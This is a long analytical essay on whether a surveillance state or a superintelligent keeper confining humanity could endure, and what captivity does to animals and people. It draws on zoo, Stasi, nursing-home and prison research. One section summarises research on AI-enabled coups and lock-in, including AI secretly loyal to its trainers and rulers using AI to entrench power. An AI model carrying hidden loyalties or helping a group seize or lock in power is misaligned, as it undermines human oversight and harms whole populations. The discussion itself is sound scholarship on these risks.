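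In 1991 Kuran illustrated the theory with ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0% protests alone. That is 10% of the population, and nobody else will join until the figure reaches 20%. Suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 20% has a bad encounter with an official and becomes willing to join at 10%. That person joins, which brings the protest to 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20% then joins, followed by the person at 30%, and so on up to the person at 80%. Nine people are now protesting, and only the person with a threshold of 100% stays at home.

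The average threshold has fallen from 47 to 46. Average discontent is therefore almost identical in these two societies, although one is quiet and the other is having a revolution. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) also points out that very small differences in the distribution of thresholds can produce completely different results. A deeply unhappy population may therefore stay quiet for years while a less unhappy one rebels.

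Eastern Europe in 1989 is the standard example. In These Times' *Reagan and Gorbachev Didn't Tear Down the Berlin Wall* traces events from marches in Hungary that spring to the opposition's election victory in Poland in the summer and revolts in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the autumn. The Stasi had plenty of information but did not foresee the revolt in East Germany. On 31 August its head, Erich Mielke, asked his officers whether another uprising like the one in 1953 was about to break out, and one assured him it was not. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass.

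It is hard to find out afterwards how unhappy people were. According to *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a summary of Kuran's work (Utopia, You Are Standing in It), people who join a movement late claim to be long-standing opponents. Kuran's theory is also hard to refute. The political scientist Andrew Nathan (2013), who applied it to China, described regime transitions, like bank runs, as inevitable but impossible to predict. The Communist Party still governs China thirteen years later, which is also compatible with the theory.

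Surveillance can interrupt a cascade in several places. In Kuran's second society, the police could arrest the person with a threshold of 0 before a protest began, and the other nine would stay at home, however angry they were. Censors could instead hide half of any protest. The first protester would then look like 5% of the population instead of 10%, so the next person would not join.

Face recognition might also remove the safety in numbers that Granovetter's rioters rely on. If the police can identify everyone in a crowd and visit them later, the thousandth protester may be in as much danger as the first. This is an inference from Granovetter's model, which he published long before police could identify whole crowds. Face recognition also has a limit, because identifying 70,000 marchers is of little use to a government that can't punish them all.

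After several generations, there might be no hidden opposition left. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a guide to Kuran's theory, raises the possibility that ideas people are afraid to express eventually stop occurring to them. People could still be miserable, but it would not occur to them to blame the government or to think that a different one would help.

The state can take some encouragement from the recent record of protest. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has found that non-violent campaigns succeed less often than in the 1990s, with the sharpest decline since 2010, as cmarmitage reports in *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*. Digital surveillance might be responsible. The campaigns have also become smaller, which could explain the decline without surveillance, unless surveillance is what keeps people at home. However, the Arab uprisings of 2011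 showed that surprise revolutions had not ended with the Cold War, and Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* argued that they remain possible wherever repression keeps people from saying what they want.

### Why earlier regimes fell, and what AI might change

A large protest can fail if the government's forces stay loyal. Chenoweth's earlier work suggested that campaigns succeed once 3.5% of the population takes part, but Bahrain's 2011 uprising exceeded that share and failed after Saudi Arabia and its neighbours sent forces to support the king. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was executed three days later.

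The economist Bryan Caplan examined the other weaknesses of totalitarian regimes in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not share their commitment. Freer countries weakened totalitarian ones even in peacetime, because their prosperity made people under totalitarian rule, including officials, lose faith in the system.

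Caplan, an economist, guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. If these guesses are right, the world government Tegmark considers necessary for a ban would be the largest step towards permanent totalitarianism.

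A world state has no foreign rivals by definition, and AI might solve the problem of succession. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that rulers with human-level AI could preserve their aims far more faithfully than any written constitution has. They could store AI systems that shared those aims in many places, and regularly compare the copies to correct errors. The systems would not grow old or abandon those aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if no outside power interfered.

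AI might also make disloyal troops less of a problem. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders. AI systems that replaced them could be openly loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal to whoever had trained them. The paper is mainly about how a small group could seize power, but the same systems could help the group keep it. The paper recommends building AI that obeys the law instead of a person, checking it for hidden loyalties and preventing a few people from having sole access to the most powerful systems. If these measures failed, Hume's point about opinion would no longer hold, because rulers would not need the good opinion of anyone, including their guards.

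Scroll.in's *A new book shows how the Covid-19 pandemic exacerbated digital surveillance*, a book extract, similarly argues that totalitarian governments failed because society was too complicated for the tools they had. That may be true of economic planning, but it doesn't explain what happened in Leipzig, where the Stasi could easily see the marchers.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

The lock-in that Finnveden and his co-authors describe requires human-level AI, but the state in Tegmark's 1984 scenario uses machine learning far below that level and bans the research that would lead to more advanced AI. If the state relies on people to run its police and army, they may grow old, quarrel or change sides. If it replaces them with AI able to do their jobs unsupervised, it comes close to the technology it exists to prevent. It could try to allow human-level AI and ban anything beyond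 it, but human-level AI would include AI that could do AI research.

Enforcing the ban also requires knowledge that the state has tried to erase, because inspectors can't recognise forbidden research unless they know what it looks like. The state would need experts who understood superintelligence well enough to stop it, and therefore perhaps well enough to build it. These experts would have better equipment than any rebel in hiding, and would face the same temptations that Bostrom describes among scientists who have a secret.

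The state's rulers may not know what their own officials think. *Uncivil Society*, by the historians Stephen Kotkin and Jan Gross, describes the fall of the communist governments in 1989 as the collapse of a ruling class more than a victory for dissidents, and compares it to bank runs. If officials hide their doubts from one another as carefully as citizens do, a cascade can start at the top, among the people who control the cameras. Surveillance of officials would make this less likely, but other officials would have to carry it out.

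Long-lived institutions also have to interpret their rules in situations that their founders did not expect. Tegmark discusses this in another scenario, where humans control a captive superintelligence. He warns that an institution can turn a utopia into a dystopia if its goals change too much, and becomes unable to adapt if they change too little. He says that most organisations fall apart after years or decades, and that only the Catholic Church has lasted for two millennia. He does not explain why the surveillance state would last several times longer. North Korea's totalitarian government has survived two hereditary successions, but it is less than eighty years old and receives a lot of help from China.

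Even if a surveillance state collapsed after two hundred years, it would still harm the people who lived and died under it, and its collapse would also end the ban on superintelligence. Doubts about whether such a state would last are therefore as much a reason to doubt that it would keep people safe as to doubt that it would oppress them forever.

Such a state may be less willing to let its people be unhappy if it still needs their cooperation. Kotkin and Gross describe how the communist governments of Eastern Europe borrowed heavily from the West, in part to pay for the consumer goods that kept people quiet. A state with reliable machines could stop paying for such goods. It might still keep people comfortable to make them easier to police, but if it could watch each person for $140 a year, it would not have to spend much on their comfort.

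## What captive animals show about survival and welfare

For about two centuries, humans have kept other species much as the AI in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario would keep humans. Modern zoos feed, house and treat animals that cannot leave, and they record births and deaths in detail. Zoos provide the largest body of evidence on what happens when a more powerful species takes charge of others' safety. This evidence is much better on how long the animals live than on how they feel, because animals can't describe their feelings.

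### Whether zoo animals live longer

Most mammals live longer in zoos. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 species. Longevity, defined as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died, was higher in zoos for 84% of the species, including all the carnivores. Species that breed fast and die young gained most, because predators, rivals and disease kill so many of them in the wild. Species that breed late and have few young gained less, and some lived slightly shorter lives in zoos.

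This measure leaves out deaths in the first year, which are common in some zoo species. It also describes the past, because it includes only generations that had more or less died out. For a species that can live 40 years, that meant animals born before 1983.

Zoos have improved since then. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* reports that females of the four species it covers now live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild. Before 1990, lifespans in zoos and in the wild were broadly similar, except that polar bears already lived longer in zoos.

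King penguins show that a long life doesn't prove good health. According to *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, males live for a median of 20.7 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. But age-related chemical changes to the birds' DNA happen faster in zoos. Regular meals and the absence of predators evidently lengthen their lives by more than the faster ageing shortens them.

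Humans breed late and have few young, so if they follow this pattern, a zoo would not lengthen their lives much, especially in countries where few people die young. But a keeper that could cure cancer would help them more than a vet could.

### Elephants and the choice of comparison

Elephants, the best-known exception to the general rule, are also slow-living. Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2008), in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, compared 786 female elephants in European zoos with 1,089 wild African females in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and 2,905 Asian females working in Myanmar's logging industry. They chose these populations because both had protection and plenty of food, so a good zoo ought at least to match their survival rates.

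| Female elephants | Median lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 |
| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 |
| African, Amboseli, without deaths caused by people | 56.0 |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 |
| Asian, born in timber camps | 41.7 |

The gap between 16.9 and 56 years is less certain than it looks, because too few of the zoo-born African elephants had died for the researchers to put an upper limit on their median lifespan. The evidence about adults is firmer. In 2005, the last year of the data, adult African females in zoos had 2.8 times the risk of death of those in Amboseli, excluding deaths that people caused there.

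In zoos, an Asian elephant's first pregnancy had a 42% chance of producing a calf that survived its first year, compared with 83% in timber camps. Moving an elephant to another zoo raised its risk of dying for the next four years. Asian elephants born in zoos also died earlier as adults than those caught in the wild, although the wild-caught ones had typically arrived at age three or four. Clubb and colleagues concluded that something before birth or in early infancy did lasting damage, and suspected stress, obesity or both. Another possible explanation is that capture kills the weakest animals. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* raises this possibility for timber elephants, and it could apply to zoo elephants too.

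*Population genomic assessment of semi-captive Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) from Myanmar* describes the timber elephants hauling logs for about eight hours a day from age 18 until they retire at 55. At night they roam the forest, find their own food and sometimes mate with wild bulls. Handlers tame the calves at about four, and *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* reports that the risk of death at that age is 55% higher than at three for males and 66% higher for females. The study of Asian elephants therefore compared two kinds of captivity, and the animals doing forced labour lived longer. Their freedom at night may be part of the reason, but they also get more exercise and live in the climate they evolved in.

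A study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants, announced by the Zoological Society of London in July 2026 (ZSL 2026), had very different results. Life expectancy was up to 21% higher for females and 44% for males in 1992–2024 than in 1960–1992. Survival in the later period matched or exceeded that of the timber elephants and of wild elephants in Amboseli and Samburu, Kenya. *ZIMS in Research*, published by Species360, which runs the zoo database, adds that infant survival rose by 6 or 7% for African elephants but only 1% for Asian females.

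Chris Lewis of Born Free objects in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?* that the study's figures for wild elephants include deaths caused by people, and that survival in Samburu is unusually poor. He also points out that infant survival in zoos was still lower than in the comparison populations for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Born Free campaigns to end the keeping of elephants in British zoos and ZSL runs zoos. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship*, whose data go back to 1910, finds that zoo elephants now survive better than some populations outside zoos and worse than others.

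Much of this dispute is about whether to count deaths from poaching. They belong in a comparison of how safe an elephant is in a zoo and in today's Kenya, but not in a test of whether confinement itself shortens elephants' lives, because guards can stop poachers without confining the elephants. People would have the same argument about a human zoo, with defenders comparing it to a world that has wars and murders and critics comparing it to a peaceful, well-run country.

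Zoos also have to replace the animals that die. *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, a longer manuscript by Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, reports that females in zoos had fewer calves than those in the comparison populations and stopped breeding early. If European zoos had relied on elephants born in zoos under the conditions of the time, their herds would eventually have shrunk by about 10% a year, halving in under seven years. A low birth rate doesn't always mean that something is wrong, since zoos that are short of room use contraception. But a keeper that relied on a small breeding population would need its members to reproduce as well as survive.

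### Judging welfare without words

Many zoos and researchers use the Five Domains model to organise what they know about an animal's welfare. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current version. Assessors examine the animal's nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions, and from these they infer the fifth domain, its mental state. For example, a lame elephant is probably in pain, and an elephant with companions is probably less lonely than one without.

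The model is a checklist for making careful guesses about feelings, which it does not measure directly. *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* also points out that it treats welfare as only how the animal feels. That may be reasonable for an elephant, but a person can feel comfortable and still judge that their life has gone badly, and the model doesn't account for that judgement. *The agency domain and behavioral interactions* includes an animal's agency in the fourth domain, as one of the things that affect its feelings. On this view, choice matters only if having it makes the animal feel better.

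Assessors also look for stereotypies, movements that an animal repeats for no obvious purpose, such as a bear pacing the same few metres of fence. If many animals in an enclosure pace, something is probably wrong with the enclosure. A single pacing animal is harder to interpret, because the habit can outlast its cause, and an animal that lies still all day may be worse off. Some zoos have given pacing animals fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac. If a treated animal stops pacing, it may feel better or may only have stopped showing that it feels bad, and the happiness factory's drugs would raise the same doubt.

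Stress hormones such as cortisol are harder for an animal to hide, and researchers can measure them in urine or dung without touching the animal. But cortisol also rises with exercise and excitement, and *Body Condition and Temperature–Humidity Index Are Associated With Cortisol Levels*, a study of 20 captive elephants in Sumatra, links it to fatness and the weather. Chusyd, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Fecal glucocorticoid metabolite and T3 profiles of orphaned elephants*, found higher levels of stress hormones in young orphans in Zambia than in elephants that had not lost their mothers, but found no such difference among older orphans. The older ones might have recovered from their loss by making friends, or they might just have got used to living with people.

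A preference test comes closest to asking an animal what it wants. Researchers offer it two things and see which it takes, or make it push a heavier and heavier door to find out how badly it wants one of them. *Free mate choice enhances conservation breeding in the endangered giant panda* describes pandas that could see and smell a neighbour on either side through barred windows. Pandas bred better when they could choose their mates. But animals can prefer things that are bad for them, such as too much food. A preference test also ranks only the options on offer. A panda that prefers the neighbour on its left might have liked a third panda much more, and for people the most revealing test would be one that lets them leave.

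### Carnivores that pace

Clubb and Mason (2003), in *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, tried to explain why snow leopards seem to thrive in captivity while polar bears develop repetitive behaviour and breed badly. According to the Associated Press (2003), they drew on more than 1,000 scientific articles about 35 species. Polar bears did worst, spending 25% of their time pacing and losing 65% of their infants, in enclosures about a millionth the size of their natural range.

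Species with larger ranges in the wild tended to pace more and lose more infants in captivity. Science News' *Carnivores in Captivity* reported that infant death rates in captivity were not related to those in the wild, so the species that did badly in zoos weren't simply the ones that also lose many young in the wild.

Many people concluded that these animals needed more space. Twenty years later, Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, tested that explanation against a dozen others, using data on pacing in 27 species and on 13,518 births in 42 species. Range size still predicted pacing, but only weakly, and it no longer predicted deaths among the young.

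A better predictor was how much of its range an animal covers in a day. The researchers treated the range as a circle of area *A* and divided the distance *d* that the animal travels daily by the circumference, giving *d* / (2√(π*A*)). A red fox scores 1.17, so each day it walks further than the distance around its range. A wolf scores 0.08 and a giant panda 0.04. Animals with low scores use one part of their range at a time. They paced more in captivity, and more of their young died.

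Excluding polar bears, which were extreme enough to distort the results, the ratio explained 44% of the variation between species in pacing and 16% of the variation in deaths among the young. The result for pacing is strong, but it rests on fewer than 20 species and doesn't show exactly what the animals miss. Bandeli and colleagues suggest that animals used to deciding when to leave and where to settle may need more control, novelty or mental challenge, and that a bigger cage alone would not help. Nobody has established which of the three works best.

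Among zoo animals, polar bears probably come closest to being safe but unhappy. They live longer than wild polar bears, but those that pace do so for a median of 52% of observed time, even though zoos have known about the problem for decades. Their cubs are not safe, since slightly more than half of those born in captivity die before they are one. Other carnivores show a milder version of the same pattern. Tidière and colleagues note that carnivores survive better in zoos but are also especially prone to abnormal behaviour.

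### The pandas' open door

If a lack of control harms captive animals, giving them some control should help. Owen, Swaisgood and colleagues (2005), in *Enclosure choice and well‐being in giant pandas*, observed four pandas when they were confined to their exhibits and when they were free to move between the exhibit and an off-exhibit bedroom. When they had this choice, the pandas showed fewer signs of agitation and had less cortisol in their urine, although they were no more or less active. BPS's *Choice and control for animals in captivity* adds that they were calmer even when they chose to stay outside.

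*Issues of choice and control in the behaviour* (2006) describes a similar test with two sibling polar bears. The bears paced less and played together more when they could enter their indoor dens. *The Visitor Effect on Zoo Animals*, a review, says that these bears rarely went in. Having the option may therefore have mattered more to them than using it.

Six animals is a small sample, and an open door gives an animal space and a quiet place to hide from visitors as well as a choice. Knowing the hiding place is there could calm even an animal that seldom uses it. To isolate the effect of choice, a zoo could open and close one panda's door at the times another panda had chosen. Both would then have the same access to the bedroom, but only one would control it. Psychologists have also studied choice in nursing-home residents, who can say what they think of it.

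The pandas gained only limited control. They could choose between two rooms, but the zoo still decided how many rooms there were, what was in them and when the experiment would end. If this much control is enough to calm a person as well, a keeper could improve life in a human zoo considerably without giving up any power.

### Universe 25

One experiment with mice has become a popular warning against comfort and safety. In 1968 the American researcher John B. Calhoun put eight mice in an enclosure he called Universe 25. *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* describes a square pen, 2.57 metres on each side, with high walls the mice could not get over. There were no predators, and Calhoun had tried to exclude infectious disease. The feeders could supply about 9,500 mice, and there was enough water for 6,150.

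The population doubled roughly every two months at first, then grew more slowly, and peaked at about 2,200 in 1970. By then many mothers were neglecting or attacking their young. Some males fought constantly, while others, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. The last young to survive were born within weeks of the peak. The remaining mice grew old and the colony died out, though it had always used less than a quarter of the food capacity.

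Universe 25 combined abundance with extreme crowding, although people often conclude that abundance destroyed the mice. At its peak it held more than 300 mice per square metre of floor, though they could also use part of the walls. *The Suicidal Animal*, a history, connects Calhoun's work with earlier research on controlling rats, in which ecologists restricted food, water and nesting sites to make the rats compete. Universe 25 had plenty of food and water, but space became scarcer with every litter, and mice that lost fights could not leave as they could have in the wild.

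Crowding may not be the whole explanation either. *Effects of Varied Housing Density on a Hybrid Mouse Strain* reports on 336 mice kept for 20 months, three to twelve to a cage. Deaths did not depend on how crowded the mice were, and females died most often in the least crowded cages, though that difference could have been due to chance. But these mice did not have to raise young together, which is where Calhoun's colony failed. Universe 25 was also a single colony descended from eight mice, and Calhoun did not run a second one with the same food and more room, so it is weak evidence that safety or plenty does harm by itself. Tegmark's zookeeper could also avoid the crowding by limiting births, as real zoos do.

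### From animals to people

Elephants are probably a better guide to people than mice are, because they live for decades, have few young and depend on their families. One objection is that elephants don't know they are in a zoo. Tidière and colleagues ask whether animals experience an enclosure as a restriction of their freedom or as a safe place to relax. A person could experience it as both, and could also compare life there with their earlier life or with the keeper's freedom.

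Animal evidence gives only weak support to the hope that people born in a human zoo would mind it less. Asian elephants born in zoos had shorter adult lives than those that had once lived outside them, and polar bears born in zoos can pace even though they have never seen the Arctic. An animal can apparently suffer from lacking something it has never had and cannot imagine. Understanding their confinement might make this worse for people, but it might also help. Unlike a tiger, which can't be told that its fence keeps poachers out, people could discuss the reasons for their confinement, accept some of them and find ways to live with the rest.

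A superintelligent keeper could also design far better enclosures. Zookeepers have had to guess what elephants want, and have taken decades to provide softer floors and more suitable companions. A superintelligence could ask people what was wrong and test its improvements quickly. That wouldn't help much if the keeper had other priorities. Zoos, for example, have kept polar bears long after learning how badly the bears adapt to captivity.

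Captivity may also change the animals. Individuals that cope with it tend to leave more offspring, and Bandeli and colleagues warn that heavy losses among the young could put zoo populations under pressures like those of domestication. People might change in a similar way if those who hated captivity had fewer children. Over ten thousand years, or about 400 generations, the inhabitants of a human zoo could become much better suited to it than the first captives were, even if the keeper never tried to breed them for it.

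## What confinement and surveillance do to people

Researchers find it hard to tell which parts of captivity make people unhappy, even though people, unlike elephants, can describe their feelings, because a keeper usually imposes several hardships together. The zookeeper and 1984 scenarios combine four: being watched, being confined, having little choice in daily life, and having no say in the rules. A prisoner endures all four, but other people can face just one. A shopper on a street full of cameras is watched, a family snowed in for the winter is confined, and a foreign engineer in a Gulf monarchy may choose her own job, flat and husband but have no vote.

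A keeper could relax some of these restrictions and keep the rest. A superintelligence might offer people many hobbies but no vote, and the state in the 1984 scenario doesn't need to lock up people who obey it. How much either change would help depends on which of the four restrictions harms people most.

### Living among informers

The best evidence on surveillance comes from East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked whether people who had lived among more Stasi informers were worse off after the regime fell. On average, 0.38% of a county's population were informers who actively spied, but the share ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%.

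The Stasi had reasons to recruit more informers in some places, such as important factories or a strong opposition, so simply comparing counties with many and few informers would be misleading. The economists instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border between two administrative districts. The districts could not make laws, but each had its own Stasi office, and some offices built much denser networks than others. Two neighbouring counties could therefore be alike in most respects except how closely the Stasi watched them. To exclude any remaining local reasons for recruitment, the economists predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district and used that prediction in place of the actual density.

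They applied this to people in a long-running household survey, which began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, and assigned each person to the county where they lived in 1989. The table shows the estimated effect of raising informer density by one standard deviation, or about 1.4 informers per thousand people.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
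| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

The loss of income is about the same as from leaving school seven months earlier. Interest in politics was lower immediately after reunification, while the economic effects took a few years to appear. Lichter and colleagues infer that surveillance damaged trust first, and that less trusting people then got less education and did worse in a market economy. The effects were smaller for people born after 1973, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

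These results depend heavily on the method. Across all East German counties, people who had lived among more informers trusted strangers slightly more, and the relationship reverses only when neighbouring counties are compared. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places where people trusted one another and took part in public life. In records from the 1920s and 1930s, they found that neighbouring counties that later had different informer densities had not differed in turnout, unemployment or religion. However, comparing counties across district borders adds only a little contrast in informer density. Neighbouring counties differed by 0.149 percentage points on average when they were in different districts, and by 0.121 when they were in the same district.

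The study also does not measure happiness, and it compares heavy surveillance only with somewhat lighter surveillance, since nobody in East Germany lived without any. The Stasi recruited people's friends and colleagues to watch them, which would give anyone reason to be suspicious. A state that relied on cameras and software could learn more about people while doing less damage to their friendships.

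### Cameras and software

Experiments on electronic monitoring have mostly found mild effects, perhaps because experimenters can't threaten participants with arrest. In *Big brother* (2024), the psychologists Kiley Seymour, Jarrod McNicoll and Roger Koenig-Robert hid pictures of faces behind a flickering pattern and timed how long 54 participants took to notice them. The participants who had been conspicuously filmed noticed the faces almost a second sooner than the others, although they said that being watched hardly bothered them. Surveillance may therefore put people on alert without their realising it. But the experiment was small and brief, and noticing faces sooner doesn't show that the participants were unhappy.

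People also seem to care who is watching. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) asked groups to think of ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or, supposedly, an AI monitored them and told them to try harder. More than 30% of participants criticised the AI's monitoring, compared with about 7% for the human's. This suggests people would object more to an AI keeper than to a human one, at least at first, though they may mind less as AI supervisors become familiar.

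There is much more evidence from workplaces. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples, totaling more than 23,000 people, and found that electronic monitoring increased stress without improving performance. Another meta-analysis the same year, by Rudolf Siegel and colleagues, put the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction at −0.10, which means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the variation in satisfaction. But workers can go home in the evening and look for another job, and employers usually can't imprison them for their opinions. In a surveillance state, fear of what the authorities might do could affect people far more than the monitoring itself.

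### Choosing a film and watering a plant

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that people in nursing homes decline partly because the staff decide almost everything for them. They tested this in a Connecticut home and published the results as *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for their own lives, offered each a plant to look after, and let them choose which night to see a film. He stressed to residents on the second floor that the staff were responsible for them.

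 Residents there also received plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff chose the film night.

Three weeks later, nurses who did not know the purpose of the experiment judged that 93% of the fourth-floor group had improved and 71% of the other group had got worse. The residents with more choice also said they were happier. In a follow-up after 18 months, Rodin and Langer reported that 7 of the 47 people on the fourth floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. Giving residents a houseplant and a choice of film night seemed to have halved their death rate.

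Rodin and Langer later published a correction because they had miscalculated the statistical significance of the difference in deaths. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* quotes their revised description of the difference as "only marginally significant". By a standard two-sided test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

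Even that figure is too generous, because it depends on counting the residents as 91 separate cases. Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments by floor, as World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* explains, so they were comparing one floor with another. A kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu on either floor could have produced the same results. The database also lists a non-response rate of 51%, with only 45 residents answering the questions about happiness. Critics have become wary of Langer's other work too. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* describes a failed attempt in 2011 to replicate her study of hotel room attendants, although that failure isn't direct evidence about the nursing home study.

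Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment at about the same time, in which students visited 40 residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted, others were only told when to expect them, and the rest had either unannounced visits or none. The first two groups both did better than the rest, so a reliable routine may provide some of the benefit that people attribute to choice. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents in 1978, after the visits had stopped, those two groups had declined sharply, while the others had stayed about the same. With ten people in each group this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a keeper might do more harm by granting choices and then withdrawing them than by never granting them.

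### Freedom and happiness across countries

Studies of whole countries have much larger samples, but they make it harder to tell what causes what. *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (Inglehart, Foa and colleagues, 2008) used national surveys from 1981 to 2007 and found that happiness had risen in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. Its regressions suggested that how much free choice a society allows has a major effect on its happiness. The surveys asked people how much "free choice and control" they felt they had over their lives, and each country's surveys were at least ten years apart (World Database of Happiness, *Study Inglehart et al. (2008)*).

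Inglehart and his colleagues think that economic growth, democracy and social tolerance made people feel freer, and that this made them happier. But cheerful people may rate both their freedom and their happiness highly, whatever their government is like. Happiness could also help sustain democracy, as Inglehart had previously argued. He also thought that solidarity, religion and national pride mattered more for happiness in very poor societies, and that free choice mattered more in secure ones. If so, people in a well-run zoo might mind their lack of choice more than people struggling to survive would.

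People can report high satisfaction with their lives in countries with little political freedom. In the 2019 *World Happiness Report*, Uzbekistan ranked first for satisfaction with the freedom to choose what to do with one's life, a measure that does not cover political freedom. Its people had never changed their government in a competitive election. In the 2025 edition, the United Arab Emirates, which has no political parties, ranked 21st for life satisfaction, just above Germany, Britain and the United States. A 2023 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found the highest share of happy people, 91%, in China.

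Some of these people may have been afraid to complain, but the results may also reflect who was surveyed. Ipsos's Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Most residents of the Emirates are foreigners, many of whom moved there for better pay and could go home if they were miserable. People in either scenario couldn't leave. Even so, many people with secure incomes, families and some choice in private life are probably satisfied without political freedom, especially if their lives are improving.

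Switzerland is a closer test of whether people value a say in the rules for its own sake, because its cantons give citizens different powers to vote directly on laws and spending. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) analysed interviews with more than 6,000 residents. Each extra point on their index of direct democracy (from 1 to 6) was associated with a 2.8 percentage point rise in the share of people who rated their lives most highly. Foreigners benefited less than citizens, although they lived under the same laws and received the same public services. Frey and Stutzer concluded that people benefit from taking part itself, as well as from any better decisions that result.

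The cantons also differ in language and culture, however. When David Dorn and colleagues re-examined the question with new data in 2008, they found no robust relationship after allowing for these differences. Even the original result concerned people who lived in a democracy, so it provides little evidence about people who can't remove their government at all.

### East Germany after 1990

Reunification gave millions of East Germans political freedom almost overnight, but it also brought new goods, a new currency, higher wages and mass unemployment, so the effects of freedom are hard to isolate. The household survey that Lichter and colleagues used did not reach the East until June 1990, seven months after the Berlin Wall fell, so it can't show how satisfied people had been under the dictatorship.

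Two 2004 papers by the economists Paul Frijters, John Haisken-DeNew and Michael Shields show how hard it is to separate the effect of income from that of freedom. Both found that East Germans became more satisfied with their lives during the 1990s. One attributed about 12% of the improvement to higher household incomes, and much of the rest to better general circumstances, such as greater political freedom. The other, *Money Does Matter!*, attributed 35 to 40% to income. Neither paper measures the effect of freedom directly. It is combined with the effects of foreign travel, cleaner air and fuller shops in the improvement that remains after the economists accounted for everything they could measure.

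Evidence from the rest of Eastern Europe suggests that freedom does not deserve all the credit. Richard Easterlin (2009) found that life satisfaction in the former communist countries fell and then partly recovered in the 1990s, roughly following their economies. People became less satisfied even as they became freer. They might have been even less satisfied without their new freedom, but it evidently did not make up for losing a job. A keeper that provided a reliable income could spare people one of the worst parts of that decade.

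### Whether misery kills prisoners

Prison is the most complete form of confinement that people commonly experience, and deaths are easier to measure than unhappiness. Prison suicides can therefore help show how far misery would undermine a keeper's efforts to keep people alive.

The median suicide rate across European prison systems was 73 per 100,000 inmates in 2023 (Council of Europe, 2025) and 69 in 2024 (Council of Europe, 2026). The largest international review, by Adrian Mundt and colleagues (2024), covers 29,711 suicides in 82 jurisdictions between 2000 and 2021. Its main results, reproduced in Palo Alto University's *Rising Suicide Rates in Prisons Call for Enhanced Clinical Assessment*, include a combined rate of 50 per 100,000 a year. National rates ranged from 3 in the Philippines to 204 in Luxembourg, but some countries probably record suicides as accidents or natural deaths.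 Male prisoners typically killed themselves at two to six times the rate of other men, and the ratio for women was between 10 and 32.

These rates are terrible, but humanity could easily survive them. A zoo with a breeding population of 10,000 people and the European rate for 2024 would lose seven people a year to suicide. If the rate stayed constant over an 80-year life, each person's chance of dying by suicide would be 1 − (1 − 0.00069)⁸⁰, or about 5%. A happiness factory with a billion inhabitants would have 690,000 suicides a year, not far below the World Health Organization's estimate for the whole world today. Whether each person would count as safe is more doubtful, especially since about one prisoner in ten attempts suicide during their sentence.

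Much of the difference between prisoners and other people existed before they were imprisoned. Prisoners are more likely to have a mental illness, an addiction or a violent past. *Suicide and community justice* gives suicide rates per 100,000 of 83 for prisoners, 118 for offenders on probation, who live at home, and 13.6 for people aged 30 to 49 in the general population. *Male suicide rates in German prisons and the role of citizenship* gives rates of 76.5 for German prisoners and 42.8 for foreign prisoners. Foreigners outside prison also have about half the German rate, so people seem to bring some of their risk, or their protection, into prison with them.

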